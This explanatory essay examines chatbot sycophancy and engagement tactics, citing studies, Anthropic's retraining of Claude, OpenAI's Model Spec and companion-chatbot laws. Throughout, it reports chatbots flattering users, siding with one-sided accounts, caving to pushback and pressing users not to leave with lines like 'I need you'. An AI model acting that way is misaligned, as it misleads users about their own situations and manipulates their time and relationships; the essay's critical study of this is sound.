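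The three complaints don't always apply together. A busy lawyer with plenty of friends can lose half an hour to "one more thing" without anyone exploiting her loneliness, and a lonely man may know exactly how the app makes money and be glad of the time he spends on it. The conflict of interest is the easiest to establish because it depends on how the company makes money and what it tells users, not on how lonely users are or what they later regret.

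### Therapists, novelists and friends

Wanting people to come back isn't wrong in itself. Therapists earn more when clients return, and novelists earn more when readers buy their next book. Friends want to see each other again because they enjoy each other's company. A novelist who ends a chapter on a cliffhanger relies on the same kind of curiosity as a chatbot that says "one more thing".

A novelist who promises more in the next chapter has usually already written it, and the book eventually ends. A language model can generate a promise to tell the user one more thing before it has generated the thing itself, and it can do this every night. It can also respond when the user tries to leave, which a novel can't. A therapist can too, but usually ends the session on time even if the client wants to continue, and works toward the client no longer needing therapy.

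A friend can say "Don't go yet" to someone because he wants her to stay, but she would have reason to worry about him if he said "I exist solely for you". People in De Freitas and colleagues' research reacted similarly to the chatbot, and one wrote on Reddit that it reminded them of "some former 'friends'". So critics who object to such messages aren't holding machines to a higher standard than people.

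Defenders of companion apps can also argue that subscriptions reward companies for providing lasting benefit. A company that depends on renewals has to offer something people still want to pay for in six months. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps have long sessions but lose a lot of their users over time, which should give companies a reason to treat people better. A flat fee also removes the direct incentive to prolong a conversation.

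This is a good argument against the crudest tactics, but renewals don't measure benefit very well. A user may renew because she would miss the chatbot, even if it no longer does her much good. And if it helps her make up with her sister, she may cancel because she has less to talk about. Physiotherapists also lose patients who recover, but those patients recommend them to others, and people may be less willing to tell their friends about a chatbot they went to for comfort.

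### The same words from a different company

Suppose a charity and a company funded by advertising run identical chatbots. When a woman says goodnight, both chatbots reply, "Before you go, have you decided whether to ring your sister?"

This question seems considerate if the charity's staff chose it because it helps people act on what they have discussed. If the company chose it because people stay longer when they are asked something, it is closer to bait, even though the woman may benefit just as much from answering. The two cases differ under accounts of manipulation that depend on the speaker's reasons. One practical test is whether the company would keep the question if it made conversations shorter.

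Other messages are objectionable whoever runs the chatbot, even a charity. A chatbot that says "I need you" is claiming a need that no chatbot is known to have, and one that says "No, you're not going" is disregarding what the user has just said she wants.

A charity could also have a reason to keep users talking, since its managers might report hours of use to funders as proof of success. Training on users' approval can produce flattery whether or not anyone sells advertising.

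The business model can also change after people have confided in a chatbot. Someone who told a Character.AI character about her marriage in 2024 was using an app with no ads. A year later the company was selling ads, and by December 2026 a new owner was waiting to take over the app and her chats.

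## How systems can be designed and regulated to validate without misleading

Reply C comforts the woman before informing her. A developer who wants a chatbot to answer this way is relying on the comfort to help her take in the information, but she might remember only the comfort.

### Validation followed by another view

In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih (2025) tested a similar combination. They asked 1,208 full-time US workers to describe something at work that had made them angry and then discuss it with GPT-4o for at least five rounds of messages. The chatbot always used *cognitive reappraisal*, which means changing how people feel by changing how they interpret what happened. If a colleague had been rude, for example, it might suggest that the colleague had problems at home. For about half the participants, it also named and validated their emotion in every message. Some participants knew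 they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to Emily Carter, an expert the researchers had invented.

| What participants believed | Validation added? | Fall in anger (7-point scale) | Perceived success in managing anger (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No | 0.92 | 3.45 |
| AI | Yes | 1.18 | 3.82 |
| Human expert | No | 1.24 | 4.03 |
| Human expert | Yes | 1.49 | 4.30 |

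When people knew they were talking to an AI, validation reduced their anger by a further 0.26 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.49), a small effect of about 0.18 standard deviations. UCLA Anderson Review concludes that an empathetic bot can do about as well as a human expert who sticks to the facts. But GPT-4o also wrote the messages attributed to Emily, the supposed human expert, so the study compared two labels rather than an AI and a human.

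Li and Shih didn't measure whether validation made people readier to accept another view. They asked participants how angry they were, but not whether they now believed the kinder explanation of their colleague's behaviour. A participant could have calmed down because she accepted that explanation or just because the chatbot was kind to her. Li and Shih do offer some indirect support, citing research in which angry people were less likely to take someone else's point of view, so calming people down may help. Validation also didn't seem to make the chatbot look less balanced.

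Reappraisal can calm someone without informing them. The chatbot's suggestion that a rude colleague has problems at home is a guess, chosen because it is calming. If the colleague is a bully, the guess is misleading, and Li and Shih themselves note that anger can move people to confront injustice. Reply C is better supported because the woman reported that her sister found out from photographs. A developer who uses the study's method should choose the second half of the reply for its accuracy rather than its calming effect.

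The validation in the study was also partly pretence. The researchers told GPT-4o to say that it shared people's feelings, and gave it examples such as "I can't help but feel a bit hurt as well" and a mention of times when it had felt the same way. Honest validation, without such claims, might work nearly as well, since people heavily discount an AI's claims of shared feeling, but neither this study nor any other has tested it.

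### When someone only wants to be heard

Suppose the woman already knows what her sister thinks and plans to ring her tomorrow. It is three in the morning and she wants some sympathy. She would learn nothing new from Reply C, and it might feel like a telling-off.

A chatbot can't tell from her message whether she is in this position or is still deciding whether to apologise. It could ask, as friends often do, "Would it help to talk about how this feels, or about what to do?" Answering takes her a few seconds and gives her control over the conversation. But people in distress don't always know what they want, and a chatbot that asked every time would soon sound scripted. Asking makes most sense when the message is ambiguous and the answer would change the reply.

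Her answer determines what kind of support to give her, but not whether she treated her sister fairly. If she chooses sympathy, the chatbot can send Reply B, which only validates her feelings. Because she asked whether she was right, it could add, "I've only heard your side, so I can't tell you whether it was the right decision." This comforts her without lecturing her or implying that she was right. People often read neutral replies as approval, so the extra sentence might not be enough, but that would be easy to test.

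A chatbot should not always offer only sympathy, even when a user asks for that. If a user were planning to humiliate her sister at a wedding, or were in danger herself, a chatbot that just listened because she had asked it to would fail her.

### A test for the boundary

Developers need a way to tell acceptable validation from sycophancy before they can train a model to avoid one and keep the other. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, a position paper from Duke University, propose that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets all of these conditions:

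1. The user expresses a belief, preference, assumption or view of herself, openly or by implication.
2. The model moves towards it, for example by agreeing, offering praise or leaving an assumption unchallenged.
3. The move comes at the expense of accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction that the user needed.

To check the third condition, they suggest asking whether a "knowledgeable, honest, objective advisor" would have said something materially different.

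Reply D meets all three conditions, because an honest adviser who had heard only one side wouldn't say the woman was right. Reply C validates her feelings without being any less accurate. Whether Reply B meets the conditions depends on what she wanted. If she wrote only that she felt awful, an adviser might well have sent the same reply. But if she wanted to know whether she had been right, an adviser would have told her that he couldn't say, which B leaves out.

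Li and colleagues also describe four ways a reply can go wrong. A model can agree outright, build on a false premise, give in to pressure without new evidence, or use praise and validation in a way that distorts the user's understanding. In the last case, a reply can be sycophantic without containing a false sentence, which fits the worry about Reply B.

The test has a weakness in cases like the woman's, because people who disagree about a family quarrel will usually also disagree about what an honest adviser would say. Li and colleagues illustrate their test with three excerpts from ChatGPT conversations, but don't report whether independent graders would reach the same verdicts. The test still improves on measures that count all emotional validation as sycophantic, like the social score that Yang and colleagues used. Training a chatbot to do well on that score would push it from Reply C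 towards Reply A, which gives the facts and no comfort.

### How Anthropic retrained Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) describes an attempt to reduce sycophancy in a widely used chatbot. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those requests for guidance, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

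An automated classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships came up much more often than spirituality, and the figures imply that they accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic conversations. In some of these, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

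Anthropic found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% for other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. More frequent pushback can explain only a little of the sycophancy in relationship conversations, however. If pushback had the same effect on every topic, a rate of 21% would produce sycophancy in about 11% of these conversations, but the actual figure was 25%. One-sided stories probably matter more, or pushback is harder to resist when the subject is a relationship.

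Anthropic used the patterns it found to write artificial conversations about relationships, such as ones where users criticised Claude's first assessment or gave a lot of one-sided detail. During training, Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's *constitution*, a document describing how Claude should behave. The grades were therefore based on written principles rather than on whether a user enjoyed being agreed with.

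To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if they had written the earlier replies. This is hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. One user had asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 explained that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described having anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Like Reply C, this response took the anxiety seriously without letting it determine the answer.

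The halved rate comes from a test using conversations that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't show that sycophancy in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%. The test conversations may also be atypical because users chose to share them through a feedback button. Picking cases in which older models failed may make any newer model look better. Anthropic used one of its own models to grade the models it tested, and its staff checked only a small subset of the grades by hand. The company acknowledges that it can't say how much the new training data contributed, because so much else changed between versions. It also doesn't know whether the franker answers changed what anyone did.

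### Rewording the message

Developers can also reduce sycophancy without retraining a model. For *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements, which varied in how certain the user sounded, whether the claim was in the first person, and whether it was positive or negative. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 questions and statements, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers for sycophancy.

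The models showed almost no sycophancy in response to questions, but their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher in response to statements. They were more sycophantic when the user wrote "I am convinced" than when the user made a plain statement, and more sycophantic with "I believe" than with "the user believes".

Dubois and colleagues then tried turning statements into questions before the model answered. The table gives their sycophancy estimates on a statistical scale where lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

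| What happened to the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The model answered it as usual | 1.13 |
| The model received an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| A separate model turned it into a question first | −0.55 |

The instruction against sycophancy helped, but rewording the user's message helped more. Using a separate model to reword it probably worked best because the answering model never saw how convinced the user was. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models on moral judgements, preferences and debates, and found that an instruction against sycophancy can increase it. Developers therefore can't assume such an instruction works until they have tested it.

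It's less clear how much rewording would help the woman. A bare question contains no opinion for the model to agree with, but she has already asked a question, at the end of a one-sided story. The Reddit posters in Cheng and colleagues' study also asked a question, and the models still sided with about half of them. To help her, a system would have to reword the story as well, for example by asking how someone might feel after learning from photographs that her family had gone on holiday without her.

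Rewording could also remove the emotional detail a reply needs to make a person feel understood. If a separate model turns "I'm heartbroken that she won't speak to me" into a neutral question about sibling estrangement, the answering model may have no sign that the user is heartbroken. The system could instead write the sympathetic part of the reply from the original message and the assessment from the neutral question. Dubois and colleagues didn't study this, and their messages were single claims with little emotion.

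### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

In October 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Under the same revision, models should acknowledge the feelings of people with delusions or mania without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. This applies Linehan's rule of validating only what is valid to cases where mistakes are especially dangerous. OpenAI also says in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it will test future models for emotional reliance before releasing them.

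OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" sensibly allows for long conversations that help someone, but it also leaves OpenAI to decide which ones do. In a March 2026 update, OpenAI reduced what it called teaser-style phrasing, such as "You'll never believe…", in one of its models. Such phrasing resembles the hint of "one more thing" that kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments.

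OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, reports that the new version is organised around five values, including honesty, human agency and care, and drops most of the detailed guidance on style. General values are easier to apply to new situations than detailed rules, but it is harder for an outsider to show that a particular reply violated them.

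The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that doesn't serve them. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while also helping the person find support elsewhere. The constitution also holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people follow, ruling out even white lies.

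The two companies therefore agree on most of the response the woman should get, but differ more on how far she can change it. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that users can override only with an explicit instruction, so that a model doesn't drift into agreement because of the mood of a conversation. Anthropic treats honesty as close to a fixed rule, though it applies to sincere claims and not role-play. Both would probably allow the pep talk before a job interview.

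These documents are statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships two or three months after publishing the constitution.

### Users' choices and the charge of paternalism

ChatGPT users can choose a general style for its replies and separately adjust its warmth and use of emojis. This is a good way to handle tone, because people differ in what they find comforting and each user's choice applies only to their own chats. It works only if the setting changes nothing but tone. Making a model warmer can make it less accurate, so companies that offer a warmth setting should check that the warmest option gets as many facts right as the coolest.

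Most people never change a setting, so the default matters more than the available options. The default can also differ between groups of users. On the day OpenAI revised the Model Spec, it made GPT-6 less flattering for people who used ChatGPT for free, on the Go plan or without signing in. It didn't change the main model on the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI didn't explain the difference in its announcement, but the main model may have needed the change less.

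One objection is that it is paternalistic for a company to give adults less agreement than they want. Many people do want agreement, and chose the more agreeable chatbot when they had a choice. They can already hear criticism from their families, and may have opened the app to get away from it.

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A chatbot that insists on explaining the sister's point of view to someone who has asked only for sympathy is being paternalistic, even if the explanation is accurate. So is one that ends a conversation because it has decided she has talked enough. But a chatbot doesn't restrict her choices by declining to tell her she was right when it has no basis for saying so. Similarly, a friend who won't call a bad poem good isn't being paternalistic, and the poet is free to ask someone else.

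She could still explicitly tell the chatbot to take her side, whatever she says. A company could reasonably allow this for a pep talk or venting, as long as the chatbot doesn't present its response as an honest assessment. The case for allowing it is weaker when she is about to act on the answer, since her sister hasn't agreed to this. One compromise is for the chatbot to follow the instruction until she asks what she should do next.

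Users' choices also depend on which models a company keeps available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It was the most sycophantic of the three models Dubois and colleagues tested, so its removal may have been good for many users' judgement. But users who were attached to it had no say, and a company that takes users' autonomy seriously owes them at least some warning and help with the change.

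### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with more serious dangers than Reply D. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI systems. Under its first paragraph, a practice is illegal if it meets all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
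- As a result, someone makes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

Reply B is very unlikely to meet these conditions. Reply D might change the woman's decision about apologising, and the Act counts harm to other people, including her sister. But a regulator would have to show that the company used a manipulative or deceptive technique, and that a longer family quarrel is significant harm. The Act would apply more readily to a companion app that made a user give up medical treatment or hand over his savings by telling him it needed him.

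Article 5 also prohibits systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but only where significant harm is likely. It doesn't mention loneliness. Severe isolation could arguably count as a social situation, but an ordinary bad week clearly doesn't.

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. As enacted, it requires operators to:

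- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person could think otherwise;
- maintain and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from those minors.

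People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. None of these duties concerns whether the chatbot's praise is deserved. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of increasing engagement, but legislators removed those restrictions before passing the bill.

New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Unlike California's law, it requires companies to remind adults as well as children that they are talking to an AI, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

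New York defines a companion more narrowly, as a system designed to simulate a lasting relationship by doing three things together: remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A general chatbot that sends the woman Reply B and asks her no questions may fall outside the law. If the law does cover it, it can send Reply D too, as long as it reminds her she isn't talking to a human. Like other AI labels, that reminder probably won't weaken the reply's effect on her judgement.

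China's internet regulator went further in its draft rules on human-like interaction services, published for comment in December 2025. The draft covers products that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally, which would include many sympathetic chatbots. It bars providers from designing products with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. It also bans emotional manipulation and services that damage people's relationships. Providers must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and let them leave an emotional companion when they ask to. Companies have to follow the final version of such rules, which can differ from the draft.

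A companion chatbot that answered a goodbye with "No, you're not going" would clearly violate the draft. Validation would remain legal, but a provider whose chatbot repeatedly turned people against their families could violate the draft by damaging users' relationships. The wording is broad enough that officials could use it against a chatbot that flatters users into cutting off their relatives, but also against one that honestly advises a woman to leave a violent husband.

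A law against flattery itself would be hard to write. To enforce it, an official or a judge would have to decide whether the woman was right to leave her sister out, and in the United States the law would probably face a free-speech challenge. A requirement to measure flattery would avoid both problems. Lawmakers could require companies to let independent testers check and publish how often their chatbots endorse one side of a quarrel. The public knows Anthropic's figure of 25% only because the company chose to measure and publish it, and a competitor with a worse figure has no reason to do the same.
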